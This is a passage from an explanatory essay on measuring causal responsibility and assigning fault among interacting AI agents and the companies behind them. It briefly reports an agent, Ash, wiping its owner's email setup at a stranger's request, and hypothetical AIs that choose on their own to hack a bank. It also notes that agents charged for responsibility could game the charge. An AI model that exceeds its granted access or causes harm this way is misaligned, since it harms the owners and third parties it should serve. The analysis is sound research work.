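*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies this to two driverless cars approaching a snowy junction from different directions. They crash unless at least one of them stops. Because of the ice, braking would fail with probability 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. In the case to be judged, neither car brakes, and they crash.

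The value of a group is the probability of a crash if the cars in the group do what they actually did, and any cars outside it do their best to prevent one. There are four groups:

- Both cars: neither brakes, so the value is 1.
- Car 1 alone: car 2 brakes and fails with probability 0.6, so the value is 0.6.
- Car 2 alone: car 1 brakes and fails with probability 0.2, so the value is 0.2.
- Neither car: both brake, and they crash only if both fail, so the value is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12.

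With two cars there are only two orders:

| Order | Car 1 adds | Car 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 joins first | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
| Car 2 joins first | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The shares add up to 0.88. The other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained if both cars had braked, and Mu and Najib assign it to neither car.

Car 1 has the larger share because it had a better chance of preventing the crash. If it had braked, it would have had a four in five chance of stopping, compared with two in five for car 2. If car 2 had been certain to stop, the shares would be 0.4 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2.

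This makes sense as a judgement of the decision not to brake, but it would give an owner who let the tyres wear out a smaller share than a careful one. Suppose the owner of car 2 had fitted winter tyres that cut its chance of failure to 0.2. Its share would double to 0.48, and car 1's would fall to 0.48. To avoid giving careful owners a larger share, an investigator could treat the choice of tyres as a separate act with its own effect on the risk.

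### The same crash under other measures

The Chockler–Halpern degree requires a model in which acts determine the outcome, so the simplest way to apply it is to treat the brakes as certain to work. Either car could then have prevented the crash by braking, so each has degree 1. Under the same assumption, the Shapley value would give each car half. Both results are correct because the degree reflects each car's ability to prevent the whole crash, while the Shapley value divides that one crash between them.

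The real brakes might have failed, so an investigator can average each car's degree over whether they would have worked. Each car was decisive if its own brakes would have held, which has probability 0.8 for car 1 and 0.4 for car 2. Each probability is how much of the risk that car could have removed by itself, but the two add up to 1.2, more than the 0.88 that both cars could have removed together.

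Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, call this second measure marginal contribution. They compare it with the Shapley value and with their own method, average participation. For every possible group, average participation splits the loss the group could have avoided equally among the members who affect that loss. It then averages each member's shares over all groups. At the junction, car 1 alone could have avoided 0.8, car 2 alone 0.4, and both together 0.88. Car 1 therefore gets (0.8 + 0.44)/3, or 0.41, and car 2 gets (0.4 + 0.44)/3, or 0.28.

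| Measure | Car 1 | Car 2 | Total | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler–Halpern degree, brakes certain to work | 1 | 1 | 2 | Finding acts that could have prevented the harm |
| Marginal contribution | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 | Estimating what one party could have prevented alone |
| Shapley value | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 | Dividing all the avoidable harm |
| Average participation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.69 | Charging agents while usually rewarding better conduct |

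### Which fairness conditions each measure meets

It is easy to agree that participants who make the same difference should get the same number, and that one who never makes a difference should get 0. All four measures in the table meet both conditions. The Shapley value has two further properties: its shares add up to exactly the avoidable harm, and a participant's share never shrinks when the amount that participant adds to every group grows. Triantafyllou and colleagues restate a well-known theorem that no other method has both of these properties and also meets the first condition.

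But the Shapley value can penalise an agent for doing better. Suppose a sales agent can ship fragile goods with or without protective packaging, which costs $600. Unprotected goods survive on a smooth road but suffer $800 of damage on a rough one. The carrier's agent takes the rough road. If the sales agent skips the packaging, the loss is $800, and the Shapley value assigns $100 of it to the sales agent and $700 to the carrier's agent. If the sales agent buys the packaging, the loss is only $600, but each agent is assigned $300, so the sales agent's share triples even though it reduced the total loss by $200.

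This happens because the calculation compares the agents with a perfect pair, which would have used the smooth road and no packaging. Once the sales agent has paid for packaging, the carrier's agent can no longer reduce the loss by itself, so the calculation assigns more of the loss to the sales agent. Average participation gives a more sensible result here, because the sales agent's share falls from $200 to $100 when it buys the packaging. But it leaves much of the loss unassigned, $400 of the $600 in the case with packaging.

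Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that some such compromise is unavoidable. No method can simultaneously treat equal participants equally, give nothing to those that make no difference, distribute the whole avoidable loss, and never assign an agent a larger share for behaviour that improves the result. They also found the problem in a simulation in which one agent could override another's steering. Under the Shapley value, the overriding agent didn't get its lowest share when it acted on an accurate picture of its partner.

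The measures also differ when agents can prevent a loss only by acting together. Suppose four agents ignore an alarm, and any two of them could have prevented the resulting $100 loss by responding. Marginal contribution assigns nothing to any agent, because none could have prevented the loss alone. The Shapley value assigns $25 to each. The Banzhaf index, a relative of the Shapley value that gives every group the same weight, assigns $37.50 to each, for a total of $150. A four-agent experiment by Triantafyllou and colleagues had the same structure and pattern of results.

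All these calculations require knowing how the agents would have behaved in other situations, and an investigator without access to another company's model has to estimate that. In the simulations, using a single best estimate typically gave agents too large a share of responsibility, and the error grew with the uncertainty. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose giving each agent the lowest share consistent with the evidence. They name this method after William Blackstone, the English jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The method never gives an agent too large a share, but it leaves more of the loss unassigned when the evidence is poorer.

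### Taking away another system's safe moves

Robots and cars often get in each other's way without colliding. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (2023) proposes measuring this by counting how many safe moves one agent's move takes away from another. The metric is that count divided by the number of safe moves the affected agent would have had if the other had moved as expected.

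Suppose a pedestrian would have 12 safe moves if a robot stayed where it was, but has only 9 because the robot drives forward. The robot's score is 3/12, or 0.25. A negative score means the robot left the pedestrian more room than expected. The score covers one short period in which everyone moves at once, and calculating it doesn't require predicting what happens next.

Like the but-for test, this measure misses overdetermination. Suppose two robots each block the same 6 of a pedestrian's 12 moves. If either had stayed put, the other would still have blocked them, so both robots score 0. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) extends the measure to groups. Replacing both robots' moves at once frees all 6 of the pedestrian's blocked moves, so the pair scores 0.5.

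They then rank agents in tiers. The first tier contains agents that restrict another agent by themselves, along with the smallest groups whose members restrict another agent only when they act together. The next tier contains agents whose effect appears only once the investigator has replaced the first tier's moves, and so on. In a simulation of a robot crossing the paths of seven pedestrians, the robot restricted three of them according to the individual scores and all seven according to the group scores.

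A full Shapley calculation has to evaluate every possible group of agents, or about a million groups for 20 agents. The tiers can require fewer, and in the robot simulation they ranked agents almost the same way as Shapley values did. However, the tiers don't give each agent a share of the responsibility. George and colleagues suggest using the tiers to find the agents that matter and Shapley values to distribute any penalties among them.

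The evidence for the group measure comes from simulations on a grid. Each agent could stay or move one to four steps in any of four directions, and none adapted to the others. In random trials with eight agents, group effects were most common when agents crossed a junction aggressively, and the effects weakened with distance. George and colleagues recommend using the measure to search large traffic datasets for cases that deserve closer study. The measure leaves out intention and knowledge, so it covers only causal responsibility.

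### The choice of baseline

Every measure compares what an agent did with something else it could have done, and the choice of that alternative can change the result more than the choice of formula. Mu and Najib, for example, assume that cars outside a group do whatever makes a crash least likely. At the icy junction, those cars would brake, regardless of which car had the right of way.

Suppose instead that car 2 had priority, so the investigator uses driving on as car 2's baseline. Car 2 did what was expected, so it adds nothing to any group and its share is 0. Car 1 should have braked, which would have cut the risk from 1 to 0.2, so its share is 0.8. If car 1 had priority, its share would be 0 and car 2's would be 0.4, with the remaining 0.6 as background risk. All three calculations involve the same cars, ice and crash, but they use different baselines.

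| Baseline | Car 1 | Car 2 | Risk assigned to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars brake | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Car 1 brakes, car 2 drives on | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Car 2 brakes, car 1 drives on | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The counts of safe moves have the same weakness. George and colleagues use standing still as the expected move for every agent, so anyone who walks across a square can appear to be restricting others. If the investigator expects the robot to drive forward and it does, the robot's score is 0 no matter how many moves it blocks. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) extends the measure from grids to continuous movement and shows that it is sensitive to the choice of expected move.

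An investigator has to choose a baseline but can report the result under more than one. If one car has the larger share under every plausible baseline, the ranking is fairly reliable. In the junction example, the ranking depends on the baseline, so the argument should be about who had the right of way rather than the arithmetic.

### Agents that expect a charge for responsibility

A developer could build a responsibility measure into an agent's goals, so that the agent considers it before acting. Mu and Najib give each car a score equal to its expected payoff minus λ times its Shapley share of responsibility, where λ sets the weight given to responsibility. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

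In their example, car 1 earns 3 by braking and 2 by driving on, and loses 3 in a crash. It always does better by braking. Car 2 earns 1 by braking and 3 by driving on, and loses 1 in a crash. When car 1 brakes, the risk of a crash is 0.12 if car 2 also brakes and 0.2 if it drives on. Car 2 can therefore expect 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 from braking and 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 from driving on, so without a charge it drives on.

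By driving on, car 2 raises the risk from 0.12 to 0.2, so its share is 0.08. The charge changes its decision only if 0.08λ is more than the 1.92 it gains by not braking, which means that λ must exceed 24. Above that price both cars brake and the risk falls to 0.12. Below it, the charge costs car 2 something but makes nobody safer. (Mu and Najib's own solution to the example is different, because its formulas give no risk of a crash when neither car brakes.)

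A charge can also encourage the wrong behaviour. If the eleven voting agents paid according to the Chockler–Halpern degree and the vote stood at 6–5 for the fraudulent payment, an approving agent could halve its charge by persuading one more agent to approve. Under the Shapley value, the sales agent would have a reason to skip the packaging. These incentives follow from the formulas, but it is unclear how strongly real agents would respond to them. A developer who plans to charge agents should at least check whether an agent can lower its charge without reducing the harm.

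The measures of safe moves allow a more direct approach. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* includes a method for planning a vehicle's path that accounts for the vehicle's effect on others. George and colleagues suggest that agents able to communicate could choose their moves together to leave other people as much room as possible.

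### Why these numbers are not shares of fault or damages

None of these numbers is yet a share of fault or damages. In the hospital case, any one of the three agents could have got the surgical kits to the hospital in time for Friday's operations, so each has degree 1 for the delay and a Shapley share of one third. But only the supplier was at fault, and the buyer has to pay the hospital first.

Shapley shares can also leave part of a loss uncovered. If the crash at the junction cost $100,000, the shares would come to $64,000 and $24,000. The calculation doesn't determine who should pay the other $12,000, or whether either car's owner should pay at all.

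Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar gap between their degree of responsibility and American law. If two rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either alone would have broken it, each thrower has degree 1/2. Under a standard principle of tort law, however, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because somebody else also caused the injury, and the owner may be able to recover the full $100, rather than $50, from one thrower if the other has no money.

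Even their measure of blame, which takes knowledge into account, does not by itself determine how much someone owes in damages. In one of their examples, a farmer sprays a field with insecticide, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs the neighbour $300, so the expected cost of spraying is $30. If the neighbour does catch a cold, there is a one in three chance that it would not have happened without the spray, which suggests damages of $100. Whether the farmer owes $100, $300 or nothing depends on whether spraying was careless and on how much proof of causation the law requires.

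## Deciding who was at fault behind the systems

A company can help cause a harm without doing anything wrong. Suppose a vaccine maker recalls a batch, but its agent sends out the wrong batch number. A wholesaler's agent forwards the notice to 40 clinics, which throw away $90,000 worth of good vaccine. The wholesaler's message was a cause, because without it the clinics would have kept the vaccine. But unless the wholesaler had reason to doubt the notice, it was not at fault for passing it on unchanged, since holding back a genuine recall could have hurt patients.

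Suppose the wholesaler had promised the clinics that an employee would compare every forwarded notice with the maker's original, and that day nobody did. Forwarding the notice caused the loss, but carelessly skipping the check did not, because the original contained the same wrong number. An investigator therefore has to apply the but-for test to the careless part of a company's conduct as well as to the conduct as a whole.

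### Duty, breach, foresight and control

To find fault, an investigator looks at the people and organisations behind each system. A duty is the care a party owes to others under the law, a contract, a professional standard or its own promise, and a breach is a failure to take that care. Foresight is what the party knew or should have known, and control is what it could have done about it. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) describes similar conditions as the usual view in philosophy, which holds that people are responsible for something only if they controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing.

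| | Developer | Deployer | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | What tests and warnings did it owe to users? | What limits and supervision did the task require? | What did it have to tell the agent or check? |
| Breach | Did it skip a test or hide a known weakness? | Did it grant too much access or ignore an alert? | Did it give a false or careless instruction? |
| Foresight | Could it expect this kind of use and failure? | Could it expect the kinds of systems its agent would meet? | Could it see that the instruction was risky? |
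| Control | Could it change the system or its default settings? | Could it restrict or stop the agent? | Could it correct or cancel the task? |

The answers depend heavily on the duty. Even automatic auditing tools such as Audita reach different verdicts when someone declares a different one.

*Agents of Chaos* asks who was at fault when the agent Ash wiped its email setup to please someone other than its owner. The candidates are the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had not restricted its access, the developers whose agent software let it run any command, and the company that trained the model. The paper leaves the question open, but the table helps narrow it down. The paper says elsewhere that the research team chose to allow unrestricted access to commands during setup. In an ordinary office, that choice would count against the owner. The software's developers would be at fault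 mainly if they had given no warning about such access or no way to limit it. The person who asked had no right to order changes to somebody else's email.

### The problem of many hands

An investigator who has identified a company may find that hundreds of people inside it each contributed a little to the harm. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains why this problem of many hands makes it so hard to blame anyone. On the usual view, people are responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In a large organisation, almost everyone has an excuse. One person could not have changed the outcome by acting differently, another did not know what colleagues were doing, and a third had no choice. If all these excuses hold, nobody is responsible. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, no matter how much each contributed.

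Thompson replies that most of these excuses are weaker than they seem. If "someone else would have done it" excuses one employee, it excuses the whole staff, because each of them could say the same. Ignorance is a poor excuse when the kind of mistake was predictable. An oil executive who rewards speed should expect shortcuts, even without foreseeing that a particular crew would skip a particular procedure. Officials who say they had no choice usually had options but disliked all of them. Responsibility is also easier to assign when the outcome is described more narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but somebody decided to omit the usual precautions at the well.

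Thompson concedes that this has limits. Even when everyone has received the blame they deserve, the total may seem small compared with the harm. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly 5 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Thompson (2014) wrote in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that four years later, investigations and court cases had still not fully settled which of several companies and individuals were responsible.

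Thompson proposes giving named people the job of monitoring how an organisation's parts work together and correcting defects. If they neglect it, investigators know whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation from the inside, but the people who know it best often depend on it. This is harder to do with agents from separate companies, because no one has the authority to appoint an overseer for all of them.

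### The responsibility gap

Thompson's reply assumes that people could have predicted the kind of mistake that occurred. In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines they can't. The argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing how it will behave.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine describes its behaviour. The operator answers for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers if it does not.
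3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so no manual can describe them in advance. It learns by trial and error, which makes some errors unavoidable.
4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control over such a machine's particular actions, so blaming either of them would be unjust.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, because the system had adjusted itself to the building since it was installed.

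The strongest reply is that designers and deployers are always responsible for a risk they chose to take. The manufacturer could not predict this particular wait, but it knew that a lift that learns by trial and error would sometimes strand people, and it sold the lift anyway. Matthias partly accepts this, saying in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. But he dismisses statistical knowledge, writing that knowing 97% of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. This is the weakest part of the argument, because taking care largely depends on statistics. A hospital that knows a pump fails in 3% of operations should keep a spare, even though it can't tell which operation will need it.

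Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are We Heading Towards a Post Responsibility Era* (2022) defends the gap. It grants that people decide whether to use AI, but points out that they have little control left after a justified decision to use it. Suppose the lift's manufacturer tested it thoroughly and warned buyers, and the shorter average waits were worth an occasional long one. People can then ask the manufacturer to justify the risk, and it has a good justification. So the fact that people choose to use AI shows that somebody must always account for the choice to run a risk, but not that somebody is always at fault when things go wrong. Matthias notes that society already accepts this in some cases. If a remote-controlled vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, nobody blames the technician on Earth, and the public shares the loss.

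AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* replies that nobody complained of a responsibility gap when automatic lifts replaced human operators. Responsibility moved to the manufacturer, the building's owner or the passenger. But those lifts followed fixed instructions, so the example doesn't answer Matthias's point about learning. Agents built on language models fall between those lifts and systems that learn, because the model usually stays the same during use but the agent's memory and the other agents it meets keep changing. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution.

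### Floridi's responsibility without fault

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers harm caused by acts that are harmless in themselves. Ethical judgments usually depend on what people intend. If Alice and Bob each intend something harmless but their actions together cause damage, neither intended the damage, so nobody is responsible if we look only at intentions.

Floridi proposes starting with the damage instead. Investigators identify the bad outcome and everyone whose actions helped cause it, and hold each of them fully responsible by default. Rules and incentives then push them to change until the outcome is acceptable. Anyone can escape responsibility by showing that they were not involved. Everyone has to know in advance that they will be held responsible this way, which gives them a reason to restrain themselves and each other.

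Two Dutch court cases show how the default can change. Traffic rules allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court held all three riders in one group fully responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. On the river Merwede, up to three boats were allowed to moor side by side. In 1931 the court held only the fourth boat to join a row responsible, because the other three could not easily move. The two booksellers in the Amazon price spiral were more like the cyclists, since either could have stopped it.

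One objection is that it is unfair to hold people responsible for harm they neither intended nor could prevent. Floridi accepts that it sometimes is, and calls such cases tragic. In other cases, he says, the advance warning makes up for some of the unfairness, and the purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent harm rather than to punish. He also admits that careful people may end up doing most of the work while reckless ones rely on them. One of his solutions is to assign more responsibility to people who could have avoided the harm more easily.

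That change makes the proposal fairer, but it also raises the question of control again. As the title suggests, Floridi distinguishes responsibility from fault. His concept of responsibility is a reasonable basis for deciding who should help put things right, but an investigator can't use it to determine who was careless.

### Whether an AI system can itself be responsible

Floridi's participants can include software that regulates its own actions, interacts with others and learns. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that opinions differ on whether only humans can bear moral responsibility, and the Oxford Uehiro Centre's article holds that current AI systems can't bear it. Matthias describes a responsible person as someone who can explain their intentions, or who is a fitting target for reactions such as resentment and gratitude. A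 language model can produce an explanation, but it is less clear whether anyone could sensibly resent it.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* argues that whoever accepts an input is responsible for using it, and that an agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. But where tracing a decision to a human becomes impractical, it suggests extending responsibility to the agents themselves. It describes a possible future in which society treats an agent first as an object, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual.

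Repairing the damage would be difficult under such an arrangement, because an agent has no money unless somebody gives it some. A law could require every agent to have a fund or insurance, but people would still pay for it. Shutting down or retraining an agent may stop it from repeating the harm, but this is hard to see as punishment when identical copies may be running elsewhere and nobody knows whether the agent has anything to lose.

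Deterrence is more promising, since developers can train agents to avoid actions that carry a penalty. But if the agent takes all the blame, the people who choose its training and permissions have less reason to be careful. This is a strong argument against holding only the agent responsible, but not against holding both the agent and its owner responsible.

Thompson considers the similar question of whether organisations are moral agents and concludes that it has little practical importance, because a court can fine them either way. The comparison with AI agents is limited, because a company owns things and a fine hurts people who can change its behaviour. Today's agents own nothing, so a fine would have to reach their owners to have the same effect.

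### An orchestrator that picks an unknown firm's agent

In an invented case, a conference organiser deploys an orchestrator that can hire other agents from an open directory. It hires a translation agent, from a firm the organiser's staff have never heard of, to translate the list of guests' allergies, then sends the translation to the caterer's agent. The translation leaves out a nut allergy, and a guest ends up in hospital.

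Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that a principal who carelessly picks an unsuitable agent may be at fault for the choice. When that agent goes on to pick others, the principal's fault is more likely to be poor supervision. In this case, the investigator should therefore look at the rules the organiser set for its orchestrator.

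The organiser could have foreseen that an open directory would include some bad translators, and that a mistake in an allergy list is more dangerous than one in a seating plan, even though it could not have foreseen that this firm would make this mistake. It also controlled what the orchestrator could do, so it could have limited the choice to firms it had tested, or asked a person to check anything about health. If it did neither, it was probably at fault.

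The translation firm was at fault if it offered its agent for medical information without testing it. The orchestrator's developer was at fault if its software gave deployers no way to restrict the choice of agents. The caterer received a list that looked complete, so it is in much the same position as the wholesaler that forwarded the recall notice. Under the rule that whoever accepts an input is responsible for using it, the caterer would be responsible too. That seems too harsh, because the caterer could have refused the list but had no way of knowing a line was missing.

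Suppose instead that the organiser had allowed only three firms, all of them tested, and one had replaced its model overnight without telling anyone. The organiser would then have taken reasonable care, and most of the fault would lie with that firm.

### Two agents that are safe alone but not together

A grower runs two agents from different developers in a greenhouse. Both have passed their own tests. The ventilation agent opens the roof when humidity rises above 85%, and the misting agent sprays water when humidity falls below 75%. One frosty night, the mist raises the humidity to 90% and the roof opens. Dry air from outside brings the humidity down to 70%, so the misting starts again. By morning the roof has opened 30 times and the cold has killed $20,000 worth of seedlings.

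The best candidate for testing the combination is someone who knew the agents would run together and could try them out. The grower knew, but may not have had the skill to design a test. If the grower paid an installer to connect the two systems, the installer had both the knowledge and the skill.

The developers had never heard of this greenhouse, but they could foresee that many greenhouses have both an opening roof and a misting system. Each developer should have tested its agent with a typical system of the other kind and told buyers how the agent responds to humidity. A developer's failure to test a combination is harder to excuse the more common that combination is.

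The order of events also matters, as it did for the Dutch boats. If the ventilation agent had worked well for a year before the grower added the misting agent, the grower had the best opportunity to test the two together. But suppose both agents had worked together for a year before the ventilation agent's developer released an update that lowered the humidity at which the roof opens from 95% to 85%. In that case the developer created the dangerous combination and should have tested it or warned the grower.

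Nobody can test every combination of agents. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and agents that find each other online may never have interacted before the day they cause harm. But each party can set limits that work no matter what the other agents do. The ventilation agent could keep the roof shut in frost, for example, or ask a person after the fifth opening in a night. If a developer could foresee this kind of harm and left out such a limit, it was careless even if it could not have tested the exact combination. If both agents had sensible limits and the seedlings still died, perhaps nobody was at fault.

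### How people judge users, AI systems and developers

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how ordinary people judge such cases. The researchers recruited about 690 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant read one version of a story in which the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts cost a bank and its customers millions of dollars. In most versions, an AI system did the hacking after a conversation with a user. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without that party.

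The table gives the average ratings for causing the loss in five of the versions.

| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | Not mentioned |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | Not mentioned |
| AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 78 | Not mentioned |
| User tells the AI to hack, developer had ignored test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
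| User asks for money, developer had not tested enough | 38 | 73 | 82 |

Giving the AI autonomy over the method raised its rating by about 18 points and lowered the user's by about 31. Letting it choose the goal as well had no significant further effect.

People also judged humans more harshly than AI systems in the same role. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI asked for money and the human decided to hack the bank. People rated the human 93, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same decision. They rated the AI that asked for money 27, compared with 51 for a human who did so.

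Participants rated the developer about as highly as the AI when the AI had chosen to hack, although the developer was further removed from the loss. Carro and Lagnado also report that adding the developer lowered the user's rating from 51 to 38 without significantly changing the AI's. The evidence for that drop is weak, because the version without a developer also mentioned that the user wanted money for a political campaign, and the other version didn't. In their first experiment, which mentioned neither the campaign nor a developer, the user's rating was 42, only 4 points above 38, and that difference could easily be chance.

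The ratings also depended on how the story described the AI. When the story presented it as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the user's rating fell to 25, even though the user had made the same request as before. A company that wants to look less responsible could describe its system as a long chain of components.

These ratings can help predict how customers or jurors will react to an accident. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense, so such reactions may influence verdicts. But participants rated each party separately, so the ratings are not shares of a loss. The results also come from one kind of story and from participants in two rich countries.

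The ratings also can't establish who was at fault. Participants gave the AI a blame rating of 78 in the first experiment, which shows that people are willing to blame software but not that it deserves blame. Matthias claims that blaming humans for what an autonomous AI does would be unjust. Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to this responsibility gap because participants still held humans responsible, but people can blame someone unjustly. The developer in the stories had also ignored test results or failed to test properly, so participants had an ordinary reason to blame it. None of the five experiments described a developer who had tested the system carefully and warned its users, which would have been a better test.

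## Automatic tools that name the responsible agent

An investigator can go through the logs by hand after a single incident, such as the late delivery of the surgical kits, but a company whose agents fail hundreds of times a day needs a faster method. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), experts took about 31 minutes to mark the faulty steps in each of the longer failed runs, which averaged 33 steps. At that speed, reviewing 500 failures a day would take more than 30 people. Researchers have therefore built tools that read the logs automatically, most of them based on a language model.

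Failure attribution means naming the agent and the step that made a multi-agent run fail. Agent accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a tool names the same agent as human experts, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the same step. High agent accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an orchestrator acts in 15 of a run's 30 steps and makes the mistake that causes the failure in step 4. A tool that names the orchestrator and step 22 gets the agent right, but an engineer who trusts it will repair the wrong thing.

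### Results since the first benchmark

Work on these tools usually starts with Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer questions that required web searches, files or calculations. A team designed by people produced 58 of these runs, which average about 29 steps. Teams assembled by a program produced the other 126, which average about 9 steps. For each run, experts agreed on the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. According to Du and Chen, the best methods in the original study named the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the right step in 14.2%.

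The newest results come from two studies published in October 2026. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent commercial models to find the mistake. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, built a more elaborate tool, EMFA, around the 2024 model GPT-4o. They compared EMFA with earlier methods, which they also ran on GPT-4o, but used a method's published result if it was better.

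| Method | Hand-designed teams: agent / step (%) | Generated teams: agent / step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12 / 4 | 29 / 19 |
| Older model reads the whole log | 48 / 5 | 60 / 16 |
| AgenTracer, a specially trained model | 64 / 21 | 64 / 37 |
| GraphTracer, a specially trained model | 70 / 28 | 67 / 44 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74 / 33 | 67 / 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 68 / 36 | 65 / 52 |
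| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 79 / 39 | 62 / 46 |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82 / 36 | 67 / 51 |

On the long runs, an older model was hardly better than chance at finding the step. The best tools now find it in more than a third of those runs and about half of the short ones. Without special help, the recent models did about as well as GPT-4o did inside EMFA.

The ranking of the recent models means little, because the percentages Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with a test on only 28 long runs and 63 short ones. Opus 4.8's 39% would be 11 of 28 runs, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so its answers may have been in some models' training data. However, stronger models have come out since the test.

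### How the tools search a log

The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and have it identify the responsible agent and the step where the fatal mistake happened. Another is to show the model one step at a time and stop at the first step it flags as the mistake. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, it has only a 38% chance of reaching a mistake in step 20. In binary search, the model picks the half of the log more likely to contain the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left. A log of 32 steps takes five rounds, so a model that picks the right half 80% of the time finds the right step in only 33% of runs.

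Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, compared these methods on TraceElephant, their benchmark of 220 failed runs from three systems. Reading the whole log found the right step in 28.1% of runs, going step by step in 16.7%, and binary search in 12.9%. In the original Who&When study, going step by step had found the right step most often. Chen and colleagues suggest that their logs were so long that the growing text overloaded the model in later rounds.

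Automatic tools often blame a late step where the damage shows instead of the earlier step that caused it. If a research agent copies the wrong year in step 3 and a calculating agent produces an absurd total in step 20, a tool may blame the calculating agent because the total looks worse than the year. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) explains that later steps can give stronger signs of failure because they inherit an earlier mistake. In one of the systems that Chen and colleagues tested, the tool found 52% of the fatal steps that occurred in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third.

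EMFA tries to avoid this error by modelling how mistakes spread. In the hospital case, it would start from the late delivery and work backwards through the information each step used, from the truck's collection to the booking and the order. It would then go forwards and mark where a mistake entered, where agents passed it on, and where somebody corrected it. Here the mistake enters when the sales agent reads "Thursday 18:00" in a different sense, and the later steps only pass it on. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. It shortlists up to four steps, and the language model then judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

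When Liao and colleagues let the model pick the shortlist without this analysis, step accuracy on the short runs fell from 50% to 29%. The structure helps, but it can also hide failures that fit neither pattern. Liao and colleagues think this may be why EMFA named the right agent less often in some longer runs.

Researchers trained AgenTracer and GraphTracer for this task on many failed runs with known mistakes. Researchers often make such runs by planting an error, but if they regenerate the whole run, the part before the error may change as well. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports that Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with 12,326 labelled runs, avoids this by replaying the recorded beginning and then planting one error. The files can also contain data that reveals where the errors are, so a tool could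 score well just by finding that data. The tests in *BLADE* (2026) first remove such data from Who&When Pro.

Labels may not be necessary. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities assigned to each step by the same model before and after reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards good results. The ratio of the two probabilities indicates how much better or worse the step is than the trained model's average choice. This method came close to the step accuracy of a specially trained tool.

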